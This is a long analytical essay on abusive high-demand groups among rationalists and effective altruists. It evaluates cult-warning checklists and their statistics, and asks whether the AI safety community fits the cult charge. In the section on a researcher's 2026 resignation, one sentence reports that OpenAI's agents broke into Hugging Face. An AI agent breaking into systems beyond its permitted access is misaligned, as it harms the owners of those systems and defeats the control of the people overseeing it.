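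Isolation alone can't explain the harm either, since plenty of lonely people share cheap housing and never hurt anyone. The ideas probably shaped what each group did, and isolation determined how far it went. Members of Leverage fought with rituals because they believed in demons, and they could keep believing because they ate, slept and worked with others who did. Dodds's history fits this, though she is a single case and never joined a group like these.

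Taylor told Brennan that rationalists learn that society is wrong about important things and that they should think for themselves, but some of them can't reach good conclusions alone, so they look for someone who seems to have thought harder. "They do outsource their thinking to others," she said, "but not to the typical authorities." Brennan notes that many effective altruists also defer to more experienced members, with no worse result than some poorly considered opinions about charities. Deference becomes dangerous when the person deferred to wants to exploit it or is wrong about something important.

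### Whether such groups are unusually common

One interviewee doubted there was anything to explain. Rape, abusive workplaces and even murder happen everywhere, this person said, and rationalists are just "more interestingly dysfunctional". The killing of a landlord over unpaid rent would normally make only the local news, but magazines send reporters if the alleged killer reads blogs about decision theory and the brain.

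It is hard to tell whether rationalists kill more often than average, because nobody knows how many rationalists there are. If there are 10,000, an average group of Americans that size would commit about one killing every two years, based on a national rate of roughly five a year per 100,000 people. Prosecutors have charged people linked to the Zizians with four killings in about two years (Maland, Lind and the Zajkos), which is four times as many. If there are 40,000 rationalists, the number is about average. A dozen people account for all four killings, so the figure is almost no evidence about other rationalists. Programmers and graduate students also presumably kill less often than other Americans, so the national average is a lenient standard.

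It is similarly hard to judge whether Brennan's count of half a dozen harmful groups is high for one community, because nobody has made a similar search through a church, a university or the rest of Burning Man, by asking exes and old friends about every strange household they could remember. The Bay Area may matter as much as the philosophy. Brennan mentions the Esalen Institute and Circling, both from outside the Rationalist community, as examples of a local interest in examining the workings of the mind. Read traces the Rationalists' methods of self-improvement to the same Californian tradition, which also produced the est seminars of the 1970s.

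Read nevertheless thinks that Rationalism creates people who are easy to draw into a cult. Its ideal member wants to improve, hopes to find friends, and changes their mind when they hear a good argument. Such a person may find it hard to dismiss a clever argument for something terrible by saying "that sounds nuts". Brennan thinks the essays appeal most to people with serious problems, and found that most members of the harmful groups were in a precarious position. Many were mentally ill, traumatised, out of work or barely able to pay for a bed. Transgender people were especially likely to be among them, because their families often cut them off and a small group could seem like a refuge.

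These are reasons to expect more harmful groups among rationalists than among accountants, for example. Other movements that promise to transform people would be a fairer comparison, because they also attract the desperate. A researcher could pick several such movements in the same city, search each equally hard, and count how many households or workplaces of a dozen people had ended in abuse.

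## Warning signs of harmful high-demand groups and how well they are tested

People deciding whether to share a house with idealistic colleagues can't wait for that research, so many look for a list of warning signs. Several such lists exist, and most were influenced by a study of Chinese political re-education in the 1950s.

### Lifton's eight criteria

In Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955, the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese people who had been through "thought reform", the Chinese Communist government's programme of re-education. Most of the Westerners had gone through it in prison, where interrogators and cellmates pressed them to confess to crimes such as spying. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), Lifton described eight features of the environment that such programmes create. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

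| Criterion | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Milieu control | The group controls what members read and whom they talk to | A commune collects phones and sends a companion on family visits |
| Mystical manipulation | Leaders stage events that seem spontaneous or miraculous | A leader hears that a newcomer's mother is ill, then claims to have sensed it |
| Demand for purity | Members must meet a standard that nobody can meet | One selfish thought makes a member unclean |
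| Cult of confession | Members must keep admitting their faults | Everyone confesses on Fridays, and someone takes notes |
| Sacred science | The doctrine is both holy and proven | A teacher treats a request for data as an insult |
| Loading the language | Stock phrases put an end to thought | "That's your ego talking" answers every complaint |
| Doctrine over person | The theory overrules what a member has experienced | A healer tells a patient that her worsening headaches show the cure is working |
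| Dispensing of existence | The group decides whose life has value | Parents hold a funeral for a son who has left |

Lifton thought that no group achieves complete control, but that many fairly moderate groups show traces of it. His interviews couldn't show how often harmless groups meet his eight criteria, because everyone he spoke to had been through the same harsh programme. Some of the criteria are hard for any serious group to avoid, since surgeons have jargon and most religions claim to possess an important truth. The details of each criterion are more useful than its heading. For example, jargon is a bad sign when people use it to end arguments, and confession is a bad sign when somebody can later use it against the person who confessed.

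### Hassan's BITE model

Steven Hassan, an American counsellor who belonged to the Unification Church in the 1970s, sorts methods of control by whether they target behaviour, information, thought or emotion. He took three of these categories from Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance and added control of information himself. His behaviour list has 22 entries, which range from regulating diet, hairstyles and leisure to permitting murder. The more entries apply to a group, the more controlling he considers it. More than half would apply to basic training in most armies. According to Freedom of Mind's *BITE model* (2023), a summary from Hassan's organisation, few groups use every method, but some methods are universal, including deceiving people, teaching them to distrust critics and former members, and making them afraid to question or leave.

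The BITE model was in use for about 30 years before anyone tested it quantitatively. In his doctoral thesis, *The BITE Model of Authoritarian Control*, Hassan (2021) analysed a survey in which 1,044 people answered 132 questions about how often a group had done things such as punish critical questions. He recruited them through his websites and social media, and through online forums for former Mormons, Jehovah's Witnesses and Scientologists. About 83% said they were former members of a high-control group, and 71% had grown up in one. The answers were so closely related that Hassan settled on a single underlying dimension, which he named authoritarian control. This result gives some support to the general idea behind the model, but little to its division into four types of control.

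Researchers often report a questionnaire's reliability as Cronbach's alpha, which usually falls between 0 and 1 and shows how well the answers to different questions agree. If there are *k* questions and the average correlation between them is *r*, then in its standardised form

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Hassan reports an alpha of .98 in one place and .93 in another. Both are high, but with 132 questions, an average correlation of only 0.27 between questions is enough to produce .98. He also worded every question in the same direction, so respondents who tend to agree with whatever they read would have raised the figure.

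A high alpha shows that the questions measure something consistently, but not that they distinguish harmful groups from harmless ones. A set of 132 questions about how much people hated school would probably also have a high alpha. Hassan included some groups he considered harmless, such as the Boy Scouts, in the list that respondents chose from, but he analysed all the answers together. He acknowledges that the survey may have attracted people who already knew his books, and he asks how anyone could test whether the model is false. His results are least informative about people who join as adults, because most of his respondents never chose to join.

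### Lalich's bounded choice

The sociologist Janja Lalich spent about ten years in the Democratic Workers Party, a small Marxist organisation in San Francisco. In her book *Bounded Choice* (2004), she compared it with Heaven's Gate, a group in which 39 members killed themselves in 1997, believing a spacecraft would take them to a higher existence. She wanted to explain how intelligent people could make such choices without being physically forced.

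Her answer has four parts: a leader whom members revere, a belief that promises to transform them completely, formal rules, and informal pressure from other members. Together these narrow the choices a member can seriously consider. The name adapts "bounded rationality", the economist Herbert Simon's term for sensible decisions made with limited time and information. Suppose a party member has worked for 16 hours and wants to go home. Everyone she knows would call leaving a betrayal, she believes the revolution depends on the party, and she has learned to see tiredness as a middle-class weakness. Nobody forces her to stay, but staying is reasonable given what she believes and whom she knows.

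Lalich treats beliefs, isolation and pressure as parts of one system, which seems more accurate for groups such as Leverage Research than blaming any one of them. But her theory is hard to test. She built it from two extreme groups, including one she had belonged to, and almost any decision to stay in a group can look like a bounded choice afterwards. Lalich also wrote a list of warning signs, *Characteristics Associated with Cultic Groups*, and tells readers not to treat it as a "cult scale" or a definitive checklist.

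### The Group Psychological Abuse Scale

Chambers, Langone and colleagues attempted a more systematic measurement in *The Group Psychological Abuse Scale* (1994). They sent about 800 questionnaires, largely through organisations that helped former cult members, and got 308 back. The respondents came from 101 groups and had belonged for an average of nearly seven years. They rated how well 112 statements described their group, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very well). The researchers found four patterns in the answers and kept seven statements for each.

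| Part of the scale | What some of its statements cover | Alpha | Average score (7 to 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Living together, rules about dating, consulting leaders on most decisions | .81 | 29.3 |
| Exploitation | Breaking the law for the group, threatening critics, making money a major goal | .75 | 23.0 |
| Mind Control | Feeling part of an elite, staying because of deception, losing the ability to think critically | .70 | 31.6 |
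| Anxious Dependency | Believing that leaving means damnation, that critics serve evil, that the leader is divine | .72 | 26.5 |

Scores on the whole scale run from 28 to 140, and its alpha is .81. This is lower than Hassan's .98 mostly because the scale is shorter. By the same formula, 132 questions that correlated with one another only as strongly as these 28 would have an alpha of about .95.

The average total was 110.7, well above the midpoint of 84. This is weak evidence that the scale works, because the respondents had left disillusioned and most had contacted an organisation that warned about cults, so high scores were to be expected anyway. Three of the seven Mind Control statements also required respondents to judge whether the group used "coercive persuasion and mind control", whether it did so without members' consent, and whether people stayed because they were deceived. A contented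 member and an angry former member could agree about everything that had happened in a group and still answer these differently.

The statement that members felt part of a special elite had the highest average, 4.86 out of 5. The worst conduct on the list was among the least typical, with approval of violence against outsiders averaging 2.69 and using women's bodies to recruit or manipulate people averaging 2.00, both below the midpoint.

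Chambers and colleagues knew they needed to compare harmful groups with harmless ones, and they report one early attempt. For a 1993 master's thesis, D. Adams gave the scale to former members of the Cincinnati Church of Christ, which many people call a cult, and of InterVarsity Christian Fellowship, a mainstream campus group. The Church of Christ scored much higher on all four parts. This is the right kind of test because all the respondents had left their groups, but it covered only two groups, and respondents may well have known which one had the bad reputation. Chambers and colleagues asked people to use the scale only for research.

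Later work has not settled how many kinds of abuse there are. *Psychometric properties of the Spanish version of the Group Psychological Abuse Scale*, based on 61 former members, found three. ICSA, the successor to the organisation that Langone ran, reports that answers from 138 English-speaking former members supported the original four. *Development and validation of the Psychological Abuse Experienced in Groups Scale*, which introduced a newer questionnaire, found only one, also among 138 former members, possibly the same people. Rodríguez-Carballeira and colleagues (2015) acknowledge that scientists have no strong consensus about which behaviours define this kind of abuse.

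The newest scale for groups seems to be the one in *Group Psychological Abuse Perpetration* (Saldaña, Antelo and Rodríguez-Carballeira, 2023), which measures abuse that members themselves commit. It could be useful for studying a group like Leverage, where some trainers both caused and suffered harm. The best recent model for further work comes from research on couples. *Development and Validation of the Psychological Abuse in Relationships Scale* (McLindon, Brown and colleagues, 2025) asked 765 women across Australia about 31 abusive behaviours, whether or not the women considered themselves victims. A similar survey could ask a broad sample of adults about every demanding group they had belonged to, including choirs and start-ups.

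### The brainwashing dispute

In the 1970s many parents came to believe that new religions had brainwashed their adult children. Campaigners told these parents that the techniques were almost irresistible and the effects would not wear off. Some parents paid "deprogrammers", at times tens of thousands of dollars, to kidnap their children and lock them up until they gave up the faith.

Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, tested these claims on the Unification Church, which Lofland and Stark had studied. The church invited her, but she waited about two years until she had independent funding and a complete list of British members. She interviewed a random sample of them, usually for eight hours or more, and lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time. British Religion in Numbers, a catalogue of surveys, lists questionnaires from 224 members and from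 217 people who had attended workshops.

In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, Barker (2011) describes following more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop near London in 1979. About 90% did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. *Tuna-fishing Messiah* (Sexton, 1984), a review of her book, reports that 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later.

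Galanter found much the same in the United States. In *Psychological induction into the large-group*, 71% of guests left after the first two days of a 21-day programme, and 9% eventually joined. Barker reports that Galanter studied 104 people, so only about nine joined.

Barker concluded that people could resist the church's methods and undo their effects, and that joining was much closer to a rational choice than to brainwashing. But she also found pressure and deception. Hosts never left guests alone, kept important facts from them and praised them constantly. According to Sexton, 18% of American members admitted that they hadn't realised which church they were joining until afterwards.

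The American Psychological Association (APA) asked a task force on Deceptive and Indirect Methods of Persuasion and Control (DIMPAC), led by the psychologist Margaret Singer, to report on cults and commercial self-improvement courses. In the APA's *Memorandum* (1987), the board responsible for the task force rejected its report for lacking "scientific rigor" and an even-handed approach. One outside reviewer, Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi, wrote that "brainwashing" explained nothing and that psychologists should not use the word. The other, Jeffrey Fisher, thought that the task force had an extremely difficult job because no good data existed, but that its evidence didn't support its conclusions. Singer later sued the APA, without success.

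Both sides have since read too much into this decision. The board rejected one report and said it didn't have enough information to take a position on the issue, but supporters of the new religions have cited the decision as proof that psychologists reject the whole theory of mind control. *Mind Control in New Religious Movements* traces this use. The reviewers objected to the report's reasoning and evidence as well as its lack of polish, so Singer's defenders would gain little by pointing out that one reviewer called it a draft.

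Researchers who study coercion have a better reply. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki argued in the 1990s that brainwashing is a way of keeping members rather than winning them, and that it works by making it harder to leave. If he is right, the 100 guests who joined after the workshops Barker studied are the relevant test, and the 900 who went home have little bearing on it. About 60 of the 100 left within two years, which is evidence against very strong control, but the figures can't show whether the other 40 stayed because they were happy or because they were afraid. Barker's study refutes the claim that a weekend of flattery can recruit almost anyone, but not the weaker claim that lies, fear and dependence keep some people in groups they would otherwise leave.

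Many campaigners now make the weaker claim in different words. The Family Survival Trust's *Coercive Control in Cultic Groups in the United Kingdom* (2025) borrows the term "coercive control" from British guidance on abuse within couples and families, and treats it as another name for brainwashing. In Australia, the Parliament of Victoria's *Inquiry into the recruitment methods and impacts of cults* (2026) examined what groups do to people and declined to judge their beliefs. Gladman (2026), in *RSA welcomes recommendations from parliamentary inquiry into coercive control in cults*, reports that the inquiry asked the state government to have legal experts review ways of making group-based coercion a crime. Focusing on conduct is an improvement because a court can establish whether someone threatened a member more easily than whether anyone controlled the member's mind.

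In *Are psychologists aware of group psychological abuse?*, psychologists in Italy rated how suitable various terms were for describing abusive groups. "Psychological manipulation" scored highest, at 4.79 out of 5, but the older term "brainwashing" still scored 4.20. About 46% also thought it acceptable to treat members of such groups who had not clearly asked for help, which is a little worrying given the history of deprogramming.

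### Former members and contented monks

Former members are often the only people who will describe what happened in a closed group, so researchers should not ignore them. But those who fill in these questionnaires are rarely typical of everyone who has left. Someone who enjoyed two years in a commune and then left for a job has little reason to join a forum for survivors. In the Parliament of Victoria's *Lived experiences of cults and high-control groups*, 94.9% of respondents reported psychological harm. All of them had chosen to answer an inquiry about harmful groups, so the figure helps to describe the harm but can't show how common it is. Current members would give the opposite impression, since Barker found that they stressed their movement's good points and kept quiet about the rest.

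People's views of a group may also change over time. Gasde (1997) gave the abuse scale to 61 former members of the Church Universal and Triumphant, an American religious movement. Their answers about how they had seen the group before they got involved did not describe an abusive one. If they remembered correctly, a newcomer who filled in the same scale after a first visit would have been reassured by the result. If leaving had changed their memories, as conversion changed the memories of the Buddhists Snow studied, their later answers are less reliable too.

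A larger problem is that harmless groups can score highly. In a monastery where everyone is content and anyone may leave, the monks still live together, follow strict rules about sex and relationships, and have given up their own careers, so they would give the top score of 5 to four of the seven Compliance statements. They also serve the abbot and consult him before big decisions, which might earn 4 for each of the other three. Their Compliance score would then be 4 × 5 + 3 × 4 = 32 out of 35, which is higher than the average for former members of the 101 groups. A healthy monastery should score much lower on the other three parts, so its separate scores on the four parts would be more informative than its overall total.

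### What a flagged group probably is

Even an accurate checklist would mostly flag harmless groups if harmful ones are rare. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 demanding groups are harmful, and that a checklist catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. It would flag 18 harmful groups and 196 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Not harmful | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 196 | 214 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 784 | 786 |
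| All | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The checklist flags 214 groups, and 18 of them, about 8%, are harmful. A member of a flagged group who concludes that it is a cult will be wrong more than nine times out of ten. The flag is still useful, because it raises the estimated probability of harm about fourfold. Passing the checklist would be more informative in this example, since only about one in 400 of the groups that pass is harmful.

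The chance that a flagged group is harmful depends heavily on how common harmful groups are among those being checked. If a friend has already noticed something alarming, the group may belong to a class in which 200 out of 1,000 are harmful. The checklist would then flag 180 of the 200 harmful groups and 160 of the 800 others, so slightly more than half of the flagged groups would be harmful.

A second checklist would repeat some of the first one's mistakes. A monastery that fails one list because it controls diet, dress and sex will probably fail the next for the same reasons. If the second list were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were independent, 29% of the groups that failed both would be harmful, so the actual share is probably lower. Hassan's survey shows a similar overlap. Answers to its questions agreed so closely that a tenth bad answer adds much less information than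 the first.

These figures are all invented. Nobody seems to have tested any of the scales on a large, varied set of groups, so the real rate of false alarms is unknown.

### Which signs separate harmful groups from intense ones

A sign is useful if harmful groups show it much more often than healthy groups that ask just as much of their members. Adams's thesis comes closest to testing this directly, but it compared whole sections of a questionnaire rather than individual signs. The order below, from most to least useful, is therefore a judgement.

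| Sign | Evidence from harmful or disputed groups | Found in healthy, intense groups? |
|---|---|---|
| Violence, threats or sexual coercion | Already a harm in itself | Rarely |
| Punishing people who question, complain or leave | Closely tied to the other signs in Hassan's survey | Sometimes, usually under published rules |
| Lying to recruits about who runs the group or what it will ask | Current Unification Church members admitted it | Seldom about anything so basic |
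| One group supplies job, home, friends and therapy | Former Leverage staff struggled after leaving | Fairly often, though seldom including therapy |
| Long, tense talks about members' minds | Brennan's ten interviews | Sometimes, as in group therapy |
| Long hours, jargon, shared housing, feeling like an elite | Former members report them constantly | Nearly always |

The first sign is the clearest, but it appears late and many harmful groups never show it. The order of the signs "punishing dissent" and "deceiving recruits" could easily be reversed. The evidence on punishment covers more groups, but nearly all of it comes from former members, while some of the evidence on deception comes from people who were still in the church and had no grudge against it. An outsider can also check for deception early by asking recruiters who runs the group, what it will expect of a new member after a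 year, and how to contact people who have left.

The signs at the bottom also apply to medical schools and Olympic rowing teams. They are popular because they are easy to see, and former members do report them, but contented members of demanding groups would report most of them too.

Checklists can also miss harmful groups. The Family Survival Trust defines a cult partly by its charismatic, authoritarian leader or leadership body. That fits former members' allegations about Black Lotus fairly well, but former staff of Leverage insist that no single person there was to blame. A staff member who checked Leverage for an authoritarian leader might have found none and kept working there.

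### Brennan's advice

People can follow most of Brennan's advice without first deciding whether their group is a cult. The simplest rule is to keep work, housing and therapy separate. The experience of Leverage's staff supports this rule, and so does the reasoning about what people lose by leaving, since someone who loses only a job still has housing and a therapist. But Benton House combined work with housing and seems to have helped its residents considerably, so the rule works better as a precaution than as a test of whether a group is harmful. Following it also costs money in a place like the Bay Area, where sharing a house with colleagues may be the only cheap way to live.

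Brennan also recommends belonging to several social groups and having several friends who aren't rationalists. When Brennan asked how people could tell that their project wasn't a cult, one interviewee said they should regularly leave the house, and the office too if there is one. This advice has better evidence behind it than most of the rest. Galanter's few recruits had weaker outside ties than the late dropouts. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people often repeated an obviously wrong answer when everyone else in the room gave it, but did this much less often when even one other person disagreed, so a single sceptical friend may help a lot.

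That friend needs to be independent of the group. Brennan suggests that before people believe something because everyone else seems to, they should check the argument themselves or ask someone outside their circle whom nobody in the group introduced. The introduction matters because whoever makes it can choose someone who agrees with them. Brent Dill allegedly had a habit of doing this, sending a complainant the one follower who agreed with him.

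People with nowhere else to go should be cautious about joining any high-demand group. Elizabeth Van Nostrand told Brennan that there is no substitute for a good BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"), the negotiators' term for what a person can fall back on if talks fail. This advice is sensible but hard to follow for the people it is meant for, because someone with no money and no home has the strongest reason to accept a free room and is least likely to find another. A small emergency fund that members could draw on without asking their group's leaders would probably help them more than the warning.

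Brennan considers it a yellow flag when a group spends most of its time together talking about psychology and social dynamics. It becomes a red flag when these conversations last for many hours and crowd out other activities, centre on members' own feelings, or are tense and no fun. A related rule is to spend time on things that can visibly succeed or fail. Both the warning sign and the rule rest on the contrast between Brennan's healthier and unhealthier groups, which is suggestive but comes from few cases. They are still easy to recommend because people lose very little by giving up long, unpleasant conversations.

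An argument also deserves less trust the longer and more abstract it is. If a conclusion depends on ten steps, each 90% likely to be right regardless of the others, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Mathematicians can rely on much longer chains because they can make each step almost certain, but that is seldom possible in arguments about ethics or the distant future. Brennan is most suspicious of arguments which conclude that harm is permissible, or that one thing is so important that nothing else matters. Some arguments for working on AI safety reach the second kind of conclusion, so a careful person would want more than one argument for doing that work.

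For the worst cases, Brennan suggests "ethical injunctions", a phrase Yudkowsky used in the Sequences. These are rules against doing certain things even when there seems to be a very good argument for them, and Brennan's example is murder. No experiment supports this approach, but there is a statistical argument for it. Sound arguments for killing someone are so rare that anyone persuaded by an argument for it has almost certainly made a mistake or been manipulated. The rule would give the wrong answer in some extraordinary emergency, but people who make exceptions whenever an argument seems strong enough will go wrong far more often.

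Brennan also advises the wider community to be honest about newcomers' chances of getting a job in AI safety, and to stop treating lives spent outside the field as pointless. The low admission rates of programmes such as MATS support the first recommendation. The second draws on interviews with people who had joined bad projects because they could find no other way to help.

Brennan also asks people to keep up ordinary friendships with anyone whose group seems to be going wrong, and not to attack the group or make their friends defend it. Barker saw the opposite approach backfire when parents had their adult children kidnapped. The children often returned to the movement more fanatical and less willing to trust their families, though most would probably have left on their own.

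## Whether the charge of being a cult fits the wider community

Lists of cult warning signs suit groups that people can join and leave, such as communes or churches. The AI safety community has no membership roll, and many of its members have never met, so it is hard to prove or disprove that it is a cult. Members had argued about this since Yudkowsky's 2007 essay, but few outsiders cared until September 2026, when a resignation made the community's fears international news.

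### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI and thought both were too focused on beating each other. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the post had more than 115 million views.

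Researchers had given similar warnings for years, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asks why Coxon's spread. The timing probably helped, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer. Coxon was also unusually persuasive. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its abilities, so safety was not his job, and he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested. Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted that Coxon was right. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above one in ten.

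*The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a Wall Street Journal profile in Hindustan Times, describes how Coxon read *Superintelligence* at school, studied mathematics at Cambridge, and joined a circle of London rationalists who wanted to remake the British government. He lived at Newspeak House, a shared house and events venue whose rooftop parties also drew a future Anthropic manager. Coxon says he relates to rationalists but opposes some practices associated with them, such as polyamory and veganism. He was not an especially obedient member either, and kept working on pretraining after a friend urged him to stop because it might endanger the world.

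Opponents of AI regulation suspected a campaign. DataRepublican's partisan account, *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, describes how right-wing posters traced the funding of non-profits such as METR, which evaluates AI models, and repeatedly found links to effective altruism. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism". The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* credits the slogan with starting the feud between the movement and the White House. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and that the New York Post called the movement a "wacky cult".

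Coxon himself says he decided on his own to leave, then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. The profile in Hindustan Times adds that they quickly amplified what he said. So a network did help him, as like-minded people usually do. That doesn't show that anyone put him up to it, although the evidence that nobody did is mostly his word.

### The case for the charge

The strongest case for calling the community a cult starts with its revered founder, Yudkowsky. He wrote the essays that newcomers read and the fan fiction that brought many of them in. He also co-wrote the recent bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Singal calls him the godfather of the "doomer" camp in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*. His followers believe that the world may end soon and that a few people who think clearly might prevent it. Many of them share houses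 and partners, and use a vocabulary that outsiders can't follow. A handful of donors pay for much of their work.

The community also has a ritual, the Secular Solstice. Duncan, a software engineer, describes the one held in December 2025, when nearly 500 people gathered in a Berkeley music hall for songs and readings with a 28-person choir. Some of them worked for organisations that were trying to build AI. The chandeliers went dark one by one, and at the darkest point Raymond Arnold, who founded the event and helps to run LessWrong, told the room, his voice breaking, that he didn't think they were going to make it. Arnold has described his role in the community as "village priest".

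Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to belong to the movement, goes further than most critics and calls effective altruism "a dangerous cult" in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026). But a critic doesn't have to find any one feature of the community sinister. The features are more worrying in combination, because someone who hears about the end of the world from housemates, friends, an employer and a funder may rarely hear a good objection, and will still feel well informed.

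### The case against it

Torres has also described these movements as a new secular religion. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* replies that atheists have looked for meaning in improving the world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that doing so is natural and not especially sinister. That seems right. Holding a ceremony about a shared fear shows that people take it seriously, but it isn't evidence that anyone controls them.

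The defenders have better evidence about who holds power. AFP notes that effective altruism has no leader or spokesperson. Brennan says that Yudkowsky shows little interest in running a cult, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him, and discourages his readers from isolating themselves. The community has also published its arguments on the open web for two decades, usually with objections posted underneath.

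The strongest evidence against the charge is that the community's members disagree about what to do. MIRI wants a halt to AI development, while other members work for the competing companies that are developing it. This split gives critics evidence for different accusations. The Trump administration fears that effective altruists will throttle the AI industry, whereas Torres calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and worries about the billions that its stock-market flotation could bring the movement. It would be strange for a cult's followers to work against each other on the question it considers most important.

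Leaving is also fairly easy for most people. Coxon's largest known loss was his equity, and that was due to his employer's vesting schedule, not the community. Many people in AI safety thought more of him for leaving.

Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, points out that the community has no formal membership, so arguments about who belongs soon become pointless. Critics and defenders both take advantage of this. Critics count the safety staff of every large AI company when they want to show the community's influence, then describe the whole community in terms of a few houses in Berkeley. Defenders count people who donate malaria nets when they want to show how varied it is, but leave out Leverage Research when someone mentions abuse. It is fairer to take the warning signs of a cult one at a time and ask how much of the community each one describes.

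### How far each sign reaches

Violence and sexual coercion are the most serious signs of a cult, and most allegations of them concern very small groups. CFAR had stopped inviting Ziz LaSota to its events years before the killings that prosecutors link to the Zizians. Brennan calls the wider community "remarkably functional". But several of Brennan's interviewees thought that the Sequences provide the raw material for a cult. Brennan believes that many people drawn in by the Sequences want to join a cult in which a trustworthy authority would perfect their thinking and give them a part in saving humanity. The wider community may therefore supply recruits to harmful groups without being a harmful group itself.

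The evidence on whether members punish dissent is mixed. *It's been a rough few months, hasn't it?*, a long critique by about ten effective altruists after FTX collapsed, says that each of them had reached most of its criticisms independently, then found in private conversations that many others agreed or were easily convinced. People had evidently been keeping quiet, perhaps because they feared for their careers or assumed they were alone. On the other hand, Holden Karnofsky published a harsh critique of the Singularity Institute in 2012 and went on to lead Open Philanthropy, the field's largest private funder, though a newcomer with no savings has more reason to be careful than he did. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is also the main backer of Transformer, which has attacked the field's insularity at length.

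Some organisations have not been fully open with recruits. CFAR taught clear thinking for years before it announced that it was focusing on AI safety, and some student organisers worked from scripts. Torres also says that an umbrella organisation for effective altruism bought a mansion in Oxfordshire for $18.5 million, and that most members learned of it only because Torres tweeted about it. That complaint is about money rather than the movement's beliefs. A newcomer can learn more about the community's beliefs in an afternoon on LessWrong than guests of the Unification Church often learned about the church's beliefs in a weekend.

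Restricting what members may read is the sign of a cult that fits the wider community least. It is also the sign people associate most with cults, according to *What makes something a cult?* by Travis M. The analysis uses data from 1,528 users of a free tool on the website Clearer Thinking. Users answer 15 questions about a group, each scored from 0 to 4, and then rate how much of a cult they think it is. Among those rating a group they belonged to or had left, discouraging outside information was the best single predictor of that rating. Unusual predictions about the future were the worst predictor, with a correlation of 0.36, and unusual practices were the second worst, at 0.41. Together, the questions explained 63% of the variation in how cultish people thought their groups were.

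The users chose to take a test about cults, and each one both described a group and judged whether it was a cult. The results therefore show what people like them mean by "cult", not which groups do harm. Still, journalists writing about the AI safety community usually lead with its predictions of extinction and its candlelit rituals, the features that by this measure are least related to being a cult.

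People in the Bay Area community commonly depend on one group for work, housing, friends and romance. Transformer reports that it would be hard to find a safety researcher there without close friends, colleagues or lovers in their own office or at a leading AI company, and that some people live with, date and talk online only to others in the community. Such dependence is much less common elsewhere. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, describes reading a book about the movement during a diplomatic posting in West Africa and flying to California for its 2017 conference. Someone in that position can lose interest in effective altruism and still keep their job and home.

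Long, tense conversations about members' own minds were typical of Black Lotus and parts of Leverage. CFAR sometimes mixed its training with therapy, but Brennan says it doesn't seem to have gone nearly as far as Leverage. Jessica Taylor and Scott Alexander disagree about what happened around MIRI. Hardly anyone reports such conversations from a government institute or a reading group in Toronto.

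Jargon, long hours and a sense of being special are common across the wider community, but they are the weakest signs of a cult. An Economist leader carried by the Hindustan Times, *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, calls the cult charge "too crude", but warns that plenty of effective altruists in Silicon Valley believe only they can be trusted with powerful AI. If they do, that is a good reason to limit their power, whether or not they are in a cult.

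The host of the Clearer Thinking podcast once guessed that people associate five to ten traits with cults and call a group "cult-y" once it has three or four. The wider community fits that description quite well. The few groups that had most of the traits were small, and most people in the community never belonged to one.

### Critics who don't need the word

Josh Marshall, who founded the news site Talking Points Memo, read the profile of Coxon and became uneasy about how many of the people warning about AI come from effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism. He thinks the popular versions of all three mix absurd and nonsensical ideas, and that this is a reason to be cautious about the warnings. He also says that he does not know enough to judge the danger, and that the absurdity of the movements does not prove AI is fine.

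Venkatesh Rao, who has had friends among the rationalists for nearly 20 years, thinks they are good at expressing doubt within a model and bad at doubting the model itself. For example, a charity analyst might lower their confidence that a project will help future generations from 80% to 60% without asking whether anyone can sensibly add up the welfare of people who don't exist yet. Rao says that people from another moral tradition or a practical trade may notice something the calculation can't represent, and that effective altruists tend to treat this as a problem for further analysis. He doesn't think their aims are bad, but he thinks they have become powerful enough to need checks and balances.

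The movement's defenders mostly answer a cruder accusation. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that its ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them. Olvera writes that many members, even in AI safety, do not expect AI to kill everyone, and that the public judges the movement by its loudest minority. Olvera's point is a fair reply to the claim that all members believe the same thing, but Rao would expect members to disagree about the numbers. Hubinger puts the risk above 10% and Arnold, according to Duncan, puts it above 50%, but both treat the question as one that a single probability can answer.

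Rao offers no way to measure the habit of thinking in probabilities, which economists and insurers share. The habit also differs from coercion, because a member who comes to agree with Rao can drop it without anyone's permission.

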